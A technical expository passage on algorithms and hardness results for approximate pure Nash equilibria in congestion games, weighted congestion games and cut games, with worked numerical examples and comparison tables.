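over all loads x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1. With quadratic costs, the maximum is at x = 2 and y = 1, where the ratio is (9 − 8 + 5)/1 = 6. Matthias Feldotto, Martin Gairing and Alexander Skopalik introduced this bound in 2014 in *Bounding the potential function in congestion games and approximate pure Nash equilibria*. For quadratic costs, the earlier method, which used the price of anarchy, gave 28.8.

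*Approximate Pure Nash Equilibria in Congestion, Opinion Formation and Facility Location Games* (Feldotto, 2018) lists the factor for many types of cost. The factor is much lower when a resource has a substantial fixed cost. For example, if a road takes nine minutes to travel when empty and each driver adds one minute, the cost with k drivers is k + 9 and the factor is only 1.1. If the cost is k + 1, the factor is 1.5.

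The stretch is the largest ratio of an equilibrium's potential to the minimum potential. For costs k, k², k³, k⁴ and k⁵, it is 2, 6, 20, 111 and 571. A better analysis cannot lower these values, because Feldotto constructs games with equilibria that reach them. The construction works when y · c(x+1) is at least x · c(x) at the loads x and y that determine the stretch, which holds for all five costs. A lower stretch therefore requires players to respond to something other than their true costs.

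### Why the inequality must hold for every subset

The analysis of the block algorithm compares potentials among the players who move in a phase. Nobody knows in advance which players these will be, so the bound on the potential must hold for every subset of players, not only for the game as a whole.

True costs meet this requirement without extra work, since linear costs, for example, stay linear when some users are fixed. Modified costs fitted to the loads of the whole game may not work in that case. Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi therefore require, for every number z of fixed users and with x and y counting only the movers,

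λ · [c(z+1) + ... + c(z+y)] ≥ y · f(z+x+1) − x · f(z+x) + [c(z+1) + ... + c(z+x)].

For every load k, setting x = 0 and y = 1 shows that f(k) is at most λ · c(k), and setting x = 1 and y = 0 shows that f(k) is at least c(k). The modified cost therefore lies between the true cost and λ times the true cost.

### Finding the costs with a linear program

The true costs are known, so the only unknowns in these inequalities are λ and the values f(1), f(2), and so on, which all appear linearly. Minimizing λ is therefore a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. With n players, the number of inequalities for each resource is proportional to n³.

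For linear costs c(k) = k, a few of the inequalities determine the answer:

1. With no fixed users, x = 0 and y = 1 give f(1) ≤ λ.
2. x = 1 and y = 1 give f(2) ≤ λ + f(1) − 1 ≤ 2λ − 1.
3. x = 2 and y = 1 give f(3) ≤ λ + 2f(2) − 3 ≤ 5λ − 5.
4. x = 3 and y = 2 give 2f(4) ≤ 3λ + 3f(3) − 6 ≤ 18λ − 21.

Since f(4) must be at least 4, λ is at least 29/18, or about 1.611. One solution that achieves this value has modified costs of 29/18, 20/9 and 55/18 (about 1.61, 2.22 and 3.06) for one, two and three users, and leaves the cost unchanged from four users on. The example above uses the first two of these costs.

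Requiring the inequality to hold for subsets raises λ slightly. If it had to hold only for the whole game, f(4) could be lower than 4, and λ could be about 1.53.

For polynomial costs, one can split a resource with cost a₀ + a₁k + ... + a_d·k^d into d + 1 resources that players always use together, each with a single power of k. One program for each power is then enough for all games. For degrees up to 5, Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi prove that the program needs to cover only the first 150 loads. For larger loads, they set f(k) to k^d times the (d+1)-th root of λ.

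The table compares the resulting factors with the earlier ones. The factor of 2 for linear costs comes from Caragiannis and colleagues, and the earlier factors for degrees 2 to 5 come from the 2014 bound.

| Degree d | Players respond to true costs | Players respond to modified costs first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + ε | 1.61 + ε |
| 2 | 6 + ε | 3.35 + ε |
| 3 | 20 + ε | 8.60 + ε |
| 4 | 111 + ε | 27.46 + ε |
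| 5 | 571 + ε | 98.14 + ε |

The method also works for other cost functions that never decrease as load grows. It uses one linear program per resource, and the factor is the largest resulting λ. The number of moves is polynomial under the same limit on cost growth as in the original algorithm.

### Why the players still stop moving

In each phase, the players in one block make p-moves according to their true costs, while those in the next block make q-moves according to the modified costs. These q-moves may raise the true potential. In the example, suppose that d costs 1.1 times as much as before. Moving from {a, b} to {d} still lowers player 1's modified cost, from 3.22 to 2.44, but it raises the player's true cost from 2 to 2.2 and so raises Φ.

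Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi instead track the potential Φ' that the modified costs define. A q-move lowers Φ' by definition. To see that a p-move does too, let C_i be the true cost and C'_i the modified cost of the player who moves. Because f lies between c and λ · c,

C'_i(after) ≤ λ · C_i(after) < (λ/p) · C_i(before) ≤ (λ/p) · C'_i(before).

The algorithm chooses p to be at least λq, so the last expression is at most C'_i(before)/q. Every p-move under the true costs is therefore also a q-move under the modified ones. A phase is then a sequence of q-moves in an ordinary congestion game, so its length is at most the initial value of Φ' divided by the smallest possible decrease per move, as in the original algorithm.

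The same fact applies to the players in the last block, who never get a second turn. They have no q-moves left under the modified costs, so they have no p-moves left under the true costs.

The proof must also bound how much the moves of the lower-cost block can raise the true potential. The original analysis bounds that block's total cost, and the modified costs raise this bound only by a factor of about λ.

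The analysis is looser in how it treats small savings, which players who make only q-moves may ignore. The proof allows each of the n players to ignore a saving of up to about λn^(−ψ) times the movers' whole potential, where ψ is the constant that sets q = 1 + n^(−ψ). The ignored savings can add up to n times as much, so n^ψ has to be much larger than n. With 100 players and linear costs, ψ = 1 gives no guarantee, while ψ = 2 gives a factor of 1.64. At ψ = 2, the bound on the number of moves in the first phase is about 6.4 · 10^36, compared with 1.6 · 10^33 for the original algorithm, which guarantees a factor of 2.0016.

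### The same program as a toll

The difference f(k) − c(k) works like a toll. If h(k) is the resource's total cost k · c(k) instead of its share of the potential, the program without the subset requirement finds tolls that limit the total cost of equilibria. Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi assume the operator refunds the tolls, so they do not count towards the total cost. These tolls lower the price of anarchy from 2.5 to 2.012 for linear costs and from 9.58 to 5.10 for quadratic costs.

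Earlier tolls by Vittorio Bilò and Cosimo Vinci achieve factors of 2 and 5, but they depend on the whole game. With the linear program, each resource's toll depends only on that resource's cost function, so it stays the same when players or other resources are added or removed.

Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi also proved that no tolls of this kind can do better. They use the dual of the linear program to construct games in which each player chooses between two identical resources and would find the same load on either. No player then gains by switching, under any shared cost function that never falls with load. The argument also works when h is the potential, so when the original costs are linear, no modified costs that depend only on the load can guarantee a stretch below about 1.53.

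### How close to the minimum potential an algorithm can get

A more general limit comes from the difficulty of minimizing the potential. Bilò and colleagues showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the minimum potential within any guaranteed factor for general costs that never fall with load. Their proof uses the NP-complete problem of deciding whether n players can each be given a pair of resources from their own list of acceptable pairs, with no resource shared. If each resource costs 1 for one user and M for two or more, the lowest potential is 2n when such a matching exists and more than M when it does not. For large enough M, an algorithm with any fixed guarantee could tell the two cases apart.

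Bilò and colleagues determined the best constant factor for polynomial costs with nonnegative coefficients. They replace each cost c(k) with the average [c(1) + ... + c(k)]/k. The total cost to the k users of a resource is then c(1) + ... + c(k), so the total cost of the new game equals the potential of the original one. They can therefore use an algorithm by Dario Paccagnan and Martin Gairing that approximates the lowest total cost as well as any polynomial-time algorithm can, unless P = NP.

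The factor depends on what happens when a resource's load is random. Suppose the load has a Poisson distribution with mean y, as it roughly does when many players each use the resource with a small probability. The best possible factor is the largest ratio between the average of h at this random load and h(y). For linear costs this ratio is (y+2)/(y+1), which is largest at y = 1, where it equals 1.5. For degree d, Bilò and colleagues proved that the maximum is again at y = 1 and equals

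Λ_d = Σ (j+2)/(j+1) · S(d, j), summed over j from 1 to d,

where S(d, j) is the number of ways to divide d objects into j nonempty groups. For d = 2, this gives 3/2 + 4/3, or about 2.83. For degrees 3, 4 and 5, the values are 6.75, 19.53 and 65.92. Their algorithm reaches Λ_d + ε for every ε > 0, and any lower factor is NP-hard to achieve.

This result limits all modified costs that can be computed in polynomial time. With such costs, the scaling algorithm of Orlin and colleagues can quickly find a state where no player can save more than a tiny fraction of Φ'. That state need not be an approximate equilibrium, but the smoothness argument still bounds its true potential by about λ times the minimum. If λ were below Λ_d, this method would solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. Better modified costs could therefore lower the factor at most from 1.61 to 1.5 for linear costs and from 98.14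 to 65.92 for degree 5. Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi concluded that significant further improvements may need new algorithmic ideas.

Using the algorithm of Bilò and colleagues for each block's first turn would not reach these limits either, because it guarantees a low potential only for the whole game. A few players with small costs could still be far from their own minimum. Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi know of no approximation algorithm besides their own whose guarantee holds for every subset of players.

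### What remains possible for other methods

The limit of Λ_d applies to methods that reach an approximate equilibrium by first bringing the potential close to its minimum, but an approximate equilibrium does not need a low potential. With linear costs, even an exact equilibrium can have twice the minimum potential, so an algorithm that found (1+ε)-approximate equilibria would guarantee a potential only within a factor of slightly more than 2 of the minimum. This factor is well above 1.5, so such an algorithm would not contradict the hardness result.

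NP-hardness is also unlikely to rule out such an algorithm. Finding an exact equilibrium is a problem in PLS, and Anagnostides and colleagues note that no problem in PLS can be NP-hard unless NP = coNP, which most researchers doubt. Approximate equilibria are at least as easy to find, since every exact equilibrium is one. The stretch at exact equilibria has to be at least Λ_d for the same reason, because if it were smaller, finding an exact equilibrium would be NP-hard.

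Showing that a factor below 1.61 is hard to achieve for linear costs would therefore probably require a PLS-hardness proof, and no such proof exists for polynomial costs of constant degree.

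## Players with different weights

A truck takes up more of a road than a car, but in an ordinary congestion game each adds 1 to the load. In a weighted congestion game, player i has a weight w_i > 0, and the load of a resource is the total weight of its users. A player's cost is still the sum of c_r(load) over the resources r it uses. Many papers multiply this sum by w_i, which doesn't affect approximate equilibria because it doesn't change the ratio between two costs of the same player.

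Ordinary congestion games are the case where all weights are equal, so their hardness results carry over to weighted games. Weights also create a new problem, because Rosenthal's potential relies on the order of arrival not mattering, and with different weights it can matter. Suppose two players with weights 3 and 1 use a road that costs x² at load x, and we add up the cost each incurs on arrival, multiplied by its weight. The sum is 3 · 9 + 1 · 16 = 43 if the heavy player arrives first and 1 · 1 + 3 · 16 = 49 if the light player does.

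With linear costs the order still doesn't matter. If the road costs x, both orders give 3² + 1² + 3 · 1 = 13. In general, a resource with cost a_r · x contributes a_r times the sum of its users' squared weights and of the products of all pairs of their weights. When player i switches, the total over all resources changes by exactly w_i times the change in i's cost, so every improving switch lowers this potential and a pure equilibrium exists.

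Weighted congestion games with exponential costs also have a potential. Caragiannis and Fanelli (2019) note in *On approximate pure Nash equilibria in weighted congestion games with polynomial latencies* that linear and exponential costs are the only smooth ones that guarantee a potential in games with three or more players.

### A quadratic game without an equilibrium

With quadratic costs, a game may have no pure equilibrium. Suppose resources a and b cost 6x, and c and d cost x², where x is the total weight on the resource. A heavy player of weight 3 chooses between {a, c} and {b, d}, and a light player of weight 1 chooses between {a, d} and {b, c}. The two always share exactly one resource, and a switch by either player changes whether its cost is 6x or x². The heavy player's total cost is 33 when they share a 6x resource and 34 when they share an x² resource, while the light player's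 is 25 and 22, so one of them always gains by switching.

| Cost of the shared resource | Cost to the heavy player | Cost to the light player |
|---|---|---|
| 6x | 24 + 9 = 33 | 24 + 1 = 25 |
| x² | 18 + 16 = 34 | 6 + 16 = 22 |

The heavy player always prefers to share a resource with cost 6x, and the light player always prefers to share one with cost x². One of them therefore always wants to switch, so they cycle through the four states forever.

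The heavy player gains little by switching, so the states in which the players share c or d are 1.031-approximate equilibria. Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues (2020) presented this layout in *Existence and Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games*, choosing the weights and coefficients to make the smallest gain as large as possible. With these choices and quadratic costs, some player can always cut its cost by a factor of about 1.054. An algorithm for finding α-approximate equilibria therefore first needs a proof that they exist.

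### Restoring a potential by changing the costs

Caragiannis and colleagues gave the first such proof for polynomial costs in 2011. They replaced every power of the load with a slightly larger expression for which the order of arrival doesn't matter. For two users with weights u and v, the square of the load is u² + 2uv + v², and the replacement is 2u² + 2uv + 2v². In general, they replace x^k with

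Ψ_k = k! · (the sum of all products of k of the users' weights, with repetition allowed).

Expanding x^k gives the same products with coefficients between 1 and k!, so Ψ_k lies between x^k and k! · x^k. Linear costs do not change, because Ψ_1 = x. The new game has the same players, weights and strategies, and is called a Ψ-game.

A Ψ-game has an exact potential, to which a resource with cost a · x^k contributes a · Ψ_{k+1}/(k+1). When a player of weight w joins the resource, Ψ_{k+1} gains the products that contain w. Each is w times a product of k weights of the resource's users, including the new one. The gain is therefore (k+1)! · w times the sum of all such products of k weights, which is (k+1) · w · Ψ_k. Multiplying by a/(k+1) gives a · w · Ψ_k, the player's weight times the resource's new cost in the Ψ-game.

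In the example, a resource with original cost x² now costs 18 for the heavy player alone, 2 for the light player alone and 26 for both.

| Original cost of the shared resource | New cost to the heavy player | New cost to the light player | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6x | 24 + 18 = 42 | 24 + 2 = 26 | 134 |
| x² | 18 + 26 = 44 | 6 + 26 = 32 | 140 |

Both players now prefer to share a or b, so these states are equilibria. Moving there lowers the heavy player's cost by 2 and the light player's by 6. Each reduction multiplied by the player's weight is 6, which equals the decrease in the potential. In the original game, the light player could still reduce its cost from 25 to 22, so the state is a 1.14-approximate equilibrium.

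For costs of degree d with nonnegative coefficients, let C_i be a player's original cost and Ĉ_i its cost in the Ψ-game. If s is a ρ-approximate equilibrium of the Ψ-game, then for any switch that leads to s',

C_i(s) ≤ Ĉ_i(s) ≤ ρ · Ĉ_i(s') ≤ d! · ρ · C_i(s').

Since the Ψ-game has an exact equilibrium, every weighted game of degree d has a d!-approximate one. The factor is 2 for quadratic costs and 24 for degree 4. Replacing x^d with Ψ_d distorts costs most for a player who is alone on a resource, where x^d becomes d! · x^d. If many small players share the resource, Ψ_d is close to x^d.

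### Approximate potentials

An α-approximate potential is a function that decreases with every α-move. Finding one proves that an α-approximate equilibrium exists, even without an exact potential, because any sequence of α-moves must then end at such an equilibrium.

For arbitrary costs that never fall with load, the total cost of all n players is an n-approximate potential, as Christodoulou and colleagues showed. When player i switches, another player's cost can rise only on the resources that i joins, and i pays the full new cost of each of those. Each of the other n−1 players' costs therefore rises by at most i's new cost. If i's switch turns s into s', the total cost changes by at most

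n · C_i(s') − C_i(s),

which is negative if i cuts its cost by more than a factor of n.

For polynomial costs, the factor need not grow with the number of players. Christoph Hansknecht, Max Klimm and Alexander Skopalik lowered it from d! to d+1 in 2014. They order the players by weight and add up the costs they would incur if they arrived in that order. Caragiannis and Fanelli lowered it to d with a simpler function, in which a resource with cost a · x^k contributes

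a/(k+1) · [(sum of its users' weights)^(k+1) + k · (sum of the (k+1)-th powers of their weights)].

With quadratic costs, the calculation is short. If a player of weight w joins users with total weight X, the expression for a = 1 rises by w · (X² + Xw + w²). The player's weight times its new cost is w · (X + w)². The ratio of the second to the first is

1 + Xw / (X² + Xw + w²),

which lies between 1 and 4/3 and is largest when X = w. Suppose a player's switch cuts its cost by more than a factor of 4/3. The function then loses at least 3/4 of the player's weighted cost on the resources it leaves, and gains at most its weighted cost on those it joins, so it falls overall. Resources that the player keeps only strengthen the inequality. Every weighted game with quadratic costs therefore has a 4/3-approximate equilibrium.

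The corresponding factors are 1.785 for degree 3 and 2.326 for degree 4, the same as Hansknecht, Klimm and Skopalik's function gives. Caragiannis and Fanelli conjecture that no function of this kind can guarantee a factor below d for every degree. Their factor is much lower if no player dominates a resource. If the other users of a resource of degree k together always weigh at least τk times as much as any one user, the factor is at most e^(1/τ), or about 1.11 for τ = 10.

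They also bounded the total cost, with each player's cost multiplied by its weight. Some d-approximate equilibrium has a total cost at most (d+1)/d times the minimum, or 1.5 times for quadratic costs.

### Games without approximate equilibria

The factor cannot drop to 1. Christodoulou and colleagues found games without α-approximate equilibria for every α below 1.054, 1.107 and 1.153 for degrees 2, 3 and 4. Hansknecht, Klimm and Skopalik had already found the same values with two-player games. Every two-player game has a 2-approximate equilibrium, so to get bounds above 2 for higher degrees, Christodoulou and colleagues used one heavy player and many light ones. Every player uses one of two main resources. A light player on the same main resource as the heavy player gains by moving to the other one, although it then shares a side resource with the heavy player. Once all the light players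 have moved, the heavy player shares a separate side resource with each of them, and the combined cost is high enough that it gains by following them to the other main resource.

For large degree d, these games show that no factor below √d/(2 ln d) guarantees that an approximate pure Nash equilibrium exists. This bound grows without limit, but slowly, and exceeds 2 only when d is above about 700. For quadratic costs, the smallest factor that guarantees existence is between 1.054 and 4/3.

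The gap is narrower with arbitrary costs. Some n-player games have no α-approximate equilibrium for any α below roughly n/ln n, and the upper bound is n. For two players the bound is the golden ratio, about 1.618, and a game with the same layout as the quadratic example reaches it. Let a and b cost 1 when the heavy player uses them and 0 otherwise, and let c and d cost 0.618 when both players use them and 0 otherwise. If the players share c or d, the heavy player can reduce its cost from 1.618 to 1. If they share a or b, the light player can reduce its cost from 1 to 0.618.

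Christodoulou and colleagues also proved that for every α below their bound for degree d, it is NP-hard to decide whether a weighted game of that degree has an α-approximate equilibrium. They reduce from the problem of deciding whether a Boolean circuit can output 1. One part of the game they construct simulates the circuit, much as in Skopalik and Vöcking's hardness proof. Each gate player chooses between a resource for output 0 and one for output 1.

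The other part is a game with no α-approximate equilibrium, whose players have tiny weights and can also choose a constant-cost resource. If the circuit outputs 1, its output player also joins every resource of this second game. Its weight makes the other resources cost so much that all the tiny players choose the constant-cost one and stay there. If the output is 0, the constant-cost resource costs more than the others, and the tiny players keep switching among the other resources forever. The whole game therefore has an α-approximate equilibrium exactly when some input makes the circuit output 1.

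The circuit part uses only players of equal weight, so it also gives a hardness result for unweighted games, where approximate equilibria always exist. For every α below 3^(d/2), it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has an α-approximate equilibrium in which a given player uses a given strategy. This bound is about 1.73 for linear costs and 3 for quadratic costs.

### Computing approximate equilibria

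An existence proof based on α-moves gives no useful bound on how many moves the players need. To find an approximate equilibrium quickly, Caragiannis and colleagues run their block algorithm on the Ψ-game. The algorithm settles the players with the highest costs first.

With weights, the algorithm can't sort players by their solo costs, because a heavy player can raise a light player's cost far above its solo cost. A player of weight 1 that is alone on a resource with cost x² has cost 1, but if a player of weight a million joins, its cost rises to about 10^12. The algorithm therefore regroups the players by their current costs as it runs, and a player may move in many phases before it settles. *Computing approximate pure Nash equilibria in weighted congestion games* (Caragiannis, Fanelli and colleagues, 2019), the full version of the work, gives a running time that is polynomial in 1/γ, where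 γ is a small tolerance, and in the number of bits in the game's description, provided the degree of the cost functions is constant.

The guarantee is again slightly above the stretch. For linear costs, the bound on the stretch rises from 2 to (3 + √5)/2, or about 2.62. For polynomial costs of higher degree d, the stretch of the Ψ-game at exact equilibria is at most 2^d · (d+1)^(d+1), and returning to the original costs multiplies the factor by up to d!, which gives a guarantee of d^(2d+o(d)).

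A move that lowers a player's cost in the Ψ-game can raise it in the original game. In the example, when the light player moves from sharing c or d to sharing a or b, its Ψ-game cost falls from 32 to 26 but its true cost rises from 22 to 25. A centrally run algorithm can still make this move, but a selfish player would not. Caragiannis and colleagues therefore also described an algorithm that uses only best responses under the true costs, but its approximation factor is much worse, d^O(d²).

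*Computing Approximate Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games via Best-Responses* improves this to d^(d+o(d)). The analysis replaces the exact potential of the Ψ-game with an approximate potential of the original game. If all weights are at least 1, this function falls whenever a player cuts its cost by more than a factor of d+1. The algorithm's lower threshold for moves is therefore slightly above d+1, and the higher one is

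p = (2d+3) · (d+1) · (4d)^(d+1),

and the final factor is close to p. The algorithm only needs a way to compute best responses, so it also works in network games with exponentially many paths.

*Computing Approximate Pure Nash Equilibria in Shapley Value Weighted Congestion Games* (Feldotto, Gairing and colleagues, 2017) changes how players share the cost of a resource. At load x, the users together pay x · c_r(x), and in an ordinary weighted game each pays in proportion to its weight. Under the Shapley value, a player pays the average amount by which its arrival raises this total, over all possible orders of arrival. For the players with weights 3 and 1 on a resource with c_r(x) = x², the total is 4 · 16 = 64. The heavy player adds 27 if it arrives first and 63 if it arrives second, so it pays 45 and the light player pays 19. In proportion to weight, they would pay 48 and 16.

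Shapley shares average over all orders of arrival, so they don't depend on any particular order, and games that use them have an exact potential. Shapley and proportional shares differ only by factors that depend on d, and a ρ-approximate equilibrium under Shapley shares is a ((d+3)(d+1)/8 · ρ)-approximate one under proportional shares. The resulting approximation factor is (d/ln 2)^d times a polynomial in d. Computing Shapley shares exactly is hard, so Feldotto and colleagues estimate them by random sampling, and their algorithm therefore succeeds only with high probability. Its running time also grows with the number of strategies, which can be exponential in network games.

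The table compares the existence results with the factors that follow from the published bounds. The figure for each of the first two algorithms is the bound on the stretch at exact equilibria multiplied by the loss from returning to the original costs. The algorithms' actual guarantees are slightly higher.

| Degree | Some games have no equilibrium below | Every game has an equilibrium at | Ψ-game | Shapley shares | Best responses |
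|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.054 | 1.333 | 216 | 320 | 10,752 |
| 3 | 1.107 | 1.785 | 12,288 | 9,400 | 750,000 |
| 4 | 1.153 | 2.326 | 1.2 million | 300,000 | 58 million |

The factor of the best-response algorithm grows more slowly with the degree than that of the algorithm for Ψ-games, but its explicit value is lower only from degree 9 on. Part of the difference comes from a generous estimate of the price of anarchy in the formula for p. With the exact value, p could be about 1,900 for quadratic costs. All these factors are still far above the 3.35 that Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi guarantee for quadratic costs and equal weights.

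### Bounded weights

Ren, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *ρ/(1-ε)-approximate pure Nash equilibria algorithms for weighted congestion games and their runtimes*, reach much lower factors with a simpler method. If all weights lie between 1 and W, they guarantee ρ/(1−ε) for any ε between 0 and 1, where

ρ = 2W(d+1) / (2W + d + 1).

For quadratic costs, ρ is 1.71 when W = 2 and 2.61 when W = 10. It never exceeds d+1.

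Their method is the plain improvement procedure with an approximate potential. Players move only if they can cut their costs by more than a factor of ρ/(1−ε), and among those, the player with the largest value of C_i(s) − ρ · C_i(s') goes first, where costs include the factor w_i. The approximate potential falls by at least this value, which is more than ε · C_i(s). The number of moves is at most of order

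(n/ε) · m · A · (d+1) · n^d · W^(d+1) · ln(n · C_max),

where C_max is the largest possible cost of a player and A is the largest ratio between two positive coefficients of the cost functions.

This bound is proportional to the value of A, so it is not polynomial in the length of the input. With 10 players, 20 resources, quadratic costs, W = 2 and ε = 0.1, it is about 8 · 10^9 for A = 100 and about 2.5 · 10^23 for A = 2^50, ignoring the constant factor. W causes the same problem, since doubling it multiplies the bound for quadratic costs by about 8. The block algorithms have much worse approximation factors, but they run in time polynomial in the number of digits.

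As in ordinary games, the bound depends on A because a player with a tiny cost may be the only one with a suitable move. If all players can choose from the same strategies, a player can copy another's move, as in Chien and Sinclair's theorem. Ren and colleagues then replace all the factors between n/ε and the logarithm with (1+W)^(d+1). The example with A = 2^50 then needs about 126,000 moves, again without the constant factor. For symmetric games with fixed d and W, the procedure is therefore polynomial in the input length.

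Ren and colleagues note that any better approximate potential would lower the factor at a similar running time, and they ask whether one exists. Caragiannis and Fanelli's function is a better approximate potential for many games. Its factor of 4/3 for quadratic costs does not depend on the weights and is below ρ when W exceeds 1.2. The same procedure with that function would come within a factor of 1/(1−ε) of the best existence result, though in asymmetric games the number of moves would still depend on the size of the coefficients.

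## Cut games and cost-sharing games

The algorithms for polynomial costs rely on costs that rise with load, but not too steeply. Cut games break this condition because a resource can have zero cost for one user and an arbitrarily high cost for two. Fair cost-sharing games break it because each player's cost for a resource falls as more players use it.

### Cut games

In a cut game, each player is a vertex of a weighted graph, chooses one of two sides, and earns the total weight of its edges to the other side. The potential is the total weight of the cut. All weights in the following results are nonnegative. Alejandro Schäffer and Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1991 that finding an exact equilibrium is PLS-complete.

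Because players now maximize a payoff, an α-approximate equilibrium is a state in which no player can multiply its payoff by more than α by switching. Let U be the total weight of a player's edges and u its payoff. After a switch it would earn U − u, so the condition is U − u ≤ αu, which is the same as

u ≥ U/(1+α).

Every player has at least half of its edge weight in the cut at an exact equilibrium, and at least a quarter at a 3-approximate equilibrium.

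A cut game is also a congestion game. Each edge of weight w becomes two resources, one for each side, which cost w(k − 1) when k of its endpoints choose that side. A player's cost is U − u and would be u after switching, so the condition for an α-approximate equilibrium is the same as before. These costs are linear with a negative constant term, and Caragiannis and colleagues proved that finding even a constant-factor approximate equilibrium is PLS-hard in general for such costs. Cut games are easier because a player's costs on the two sides always add up to U. A player who makes an α-move raises the weight of the cut by more than (α−1)/(α+1) · U, which is U/2 for α = 3.

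### Why a heavy cut is not enough

The algorithm of Michel Goemans and David Williamson finds a cut whose expected weight is at least 0.878 times the maximum. *$O(\log n)$-Approximation Algorithms for Bipartiteness Ratio* (2025) notes that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more if the unique games conjecture holds. Even a cut much closer to the maximum can leave a vertex with light edges on the wrong side. Suppose A and B are on opposite sides and joined by an edge of weight 1000, and C has an edge of weight 9 to A and one of weight 1 to B. If C is on A's side, the cut weighs 1001, or 99.2 per cent of the maximum of 1009, but switching sides would multiply C's payoff by 9.

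An exact equilibrium in a cut game can give a cut with only half the maximum weight. In a square with four equal edges, putting two neighbours on each side leaves every vertex with one edge in the cut and one outside it. No vertex gains by switching, although this cut contains two edges and the maximum cut contains all four.

Improvement moves do not solve the problem quickly either. *Approximating Pure Nash Equilibrium in Cut, Party Affiliation, and Satisfiability Games* (Bhalgat, Chakraborty and Khanna, 2010) constructs, for any b ≥ 10, a cut game with 4b + 2 players that behaves like a b-bit counter. From one starting state, every sequence of (1+ε)-moves has length exponential in b if ε is below 1/(2b). Repeatedly making (1+ε)-moves is therefore not an FPTAS for cut games. The construction does not settle the case of fixed ε, because ε = 0.01, for example, limits it to 49 bits and 198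 players.

If every vertex has at most d edges, a (d − 1)-approximate equilibrium is easy to find. Choose each vertex's heaviest edge, breaking ties by a fixed numbering of the edges. The chosen edges contain no cycle, so some cut includes all of them. At least 1/d of each vertex's total edge weight is then in the cut, so switching sides multiplies its payoff by at most d − 1. But d can be as large as n − 1 in a graph with n vertices.

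### A factor of 3 from layers

Bhalgat and colleagues gave the first polynomial-time algorithm with a constant approximation factor, 3 + ε. It sorts the players into layers by U, each spanning a factor of 3n. It then moves players down one layer at a time until every player has at least half of its edge weight on edges to its own layer or higher ones.

No player moves down more than once. Let U_min be the smallest U in the game. Every player below layer i initially has U less than U_min · (3n)^i, so the edges that cross the boundary below layer i initially have total weight less than n · U_min · (3n)^i. When a player drops from layer i to layer i − 1, more than half of its weight stops crossing this boundary and less than half starts to, so the total never grows. The player's edges to layers below its new one cross the next boundary down, where the total is at most n · U_min · (3n)^(i−1).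 That is at most a third of the player's own U, so the player stays in its new layer.

The algorithm works from the top layer down. Players in the current layer make (1+ε/2)-moves, counting only edges to their own or higher layers, and then stay fixed. Within a layer, U varies by a factor of at most 9n², so the total number of moves is O(n⁴/ε). The weight each player counts is at least half of U, and the player keeps at least 1/(2 + ε/2) of it. Its payoff is therefore at least U/(4+ε) even if it loses every edge to a lower layer, which gives the factor 3 + ε.

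The method extends to games in which the players are true/false variables and each earns the weight of the satisfied clauses that contain it. The approximation factor is 2k − 1 + ε for clauses of at most k literals, or 7 + ε for four literals. In Scheder and Tantow's game, each variable's cost is instead the weight of the failed clauses that contain it. With clauses of four literals, computing an approximate equilibrium of that game is PLS-hard for every constant factor. The two versions have the same exact equilibria but very different approximate ones. If a flip changes a variable's failed weight from 3 to 1 and its satisfied weight from 1000 to 1002, it cuts the cost by a factor of 3 but raises the payoff by only 0.2 per cent.

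### Moving many players at once

Caragiannis, Fanelli and Gravin also reached a factor of 3 in 2014 by adapting the block algorithm for congestion games. Their factor comes from the stretch. In a cut game, the stretch of a set R of players is the factor by which the weight of the cut edges touching R would grow if everyone in R switched sides at once.

At an exact equilibrium, the stretch is at most 3. Let a be the weight of the cut edges inside R, h the weight of the cut edges from R to other players, and g the weight of the uncut edges from R to other players. The members of R together earn 2a + h, which is at least g because none of them gains by switching alone. If they all switch, the edges inside R keep their status, while the cut edges from R to other players become uncut and the uncut ones become cut. The weight of the cut edges that touch R therefore changes from a + h to a + g,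 which is at most 3a + h and so at most three times the original weight.

A game with two players and two fixed vertices reaches the bound. Player 1 is on the left and player 2 is on the right, with an edge of weight 1 between them. Each player also has an edge of weight 1 to a fixed vertex on its own side. Each player earns 1 and would still earn 1 after switching alone. If both switch, the cut grows from one edge to all three.

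Caragiannis and Jiang (2022), in *Computing better approximate pure Nash equilibria in cut games via semidefinite programming*, therefore let a set of players switch at the same time. Given a target t for the stretch, they look for a set R of players in the current block for which the new weight minus t times the old weight is positive. Each edge of weight w contributes to this difference as follows.

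| Edge before the switch | One endpoint in R | Both endpoints in R |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the cut | +w | 0 |
| In the cut | −t · w | −(t−1) · w |

With t = 2.74, the set of both players in the example scores 2 − 1.74 = 0.26.

Trying every set would take exponential time, so a semidefinite program replaces each yes-or-no choice with a unit vector. A reference vector stands for "switch" and its opposite for "stay", but the unit vector can also point in any direction in between. The entries in the table become combinations of inner products. For example, an edge outside the cut contributes w · (1 − v_j · v_k)/2, which is w if the two endpoints' vectors are opposite and 0 if they are equal. A further constraint excludes the empty set. Such programs can be solved efficiently. Every nonempty set of players corresponds to an allowed solution, so if the maximum is zero or negative, no set in the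 block has a stretch above t.

### Turning vectors into switches

If the maximum is positive, the algorithm must then turn the vectors into a set of players. Goemans and Williamson do this by cutting the space with a random plane through the origin, which separates two vectors with probability proportional to the angle between them. This method works badly for edges already in the cut. Suppose one endpoint stays and the other's vector is 0.1 radians away from "stay". The program's penalty for this edge is 0.0025 · t · w, but a random plane would separate the vectors with probability 0.032, about 13 times the factor 0.0025 in the penalty.

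Caragiannis and Jiang first rotate each vector within the plane it forms with the reference vector, changing its angle to that vector from θ to (π/2)(1 − cos θ). The random plane then selects the player with probability exactly (1 + cos θ)/2, which is 0.0025 in the example.

After the rotation, an edge outside the cut enters it with a probability of at least half its value in the program. An edge in the cut leaves it with a probability of at most half of what the program charges, provided that t is at least

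(1 + 2√13)/3,

which is just under 2.7371. The expected gain is therefore at least half the program's maximum. Caragiannis and Jiang proved the bound for edges in the cut when the two vectors lie in one plane with the reference vector, and checked all other cases by extensive numerical computation.

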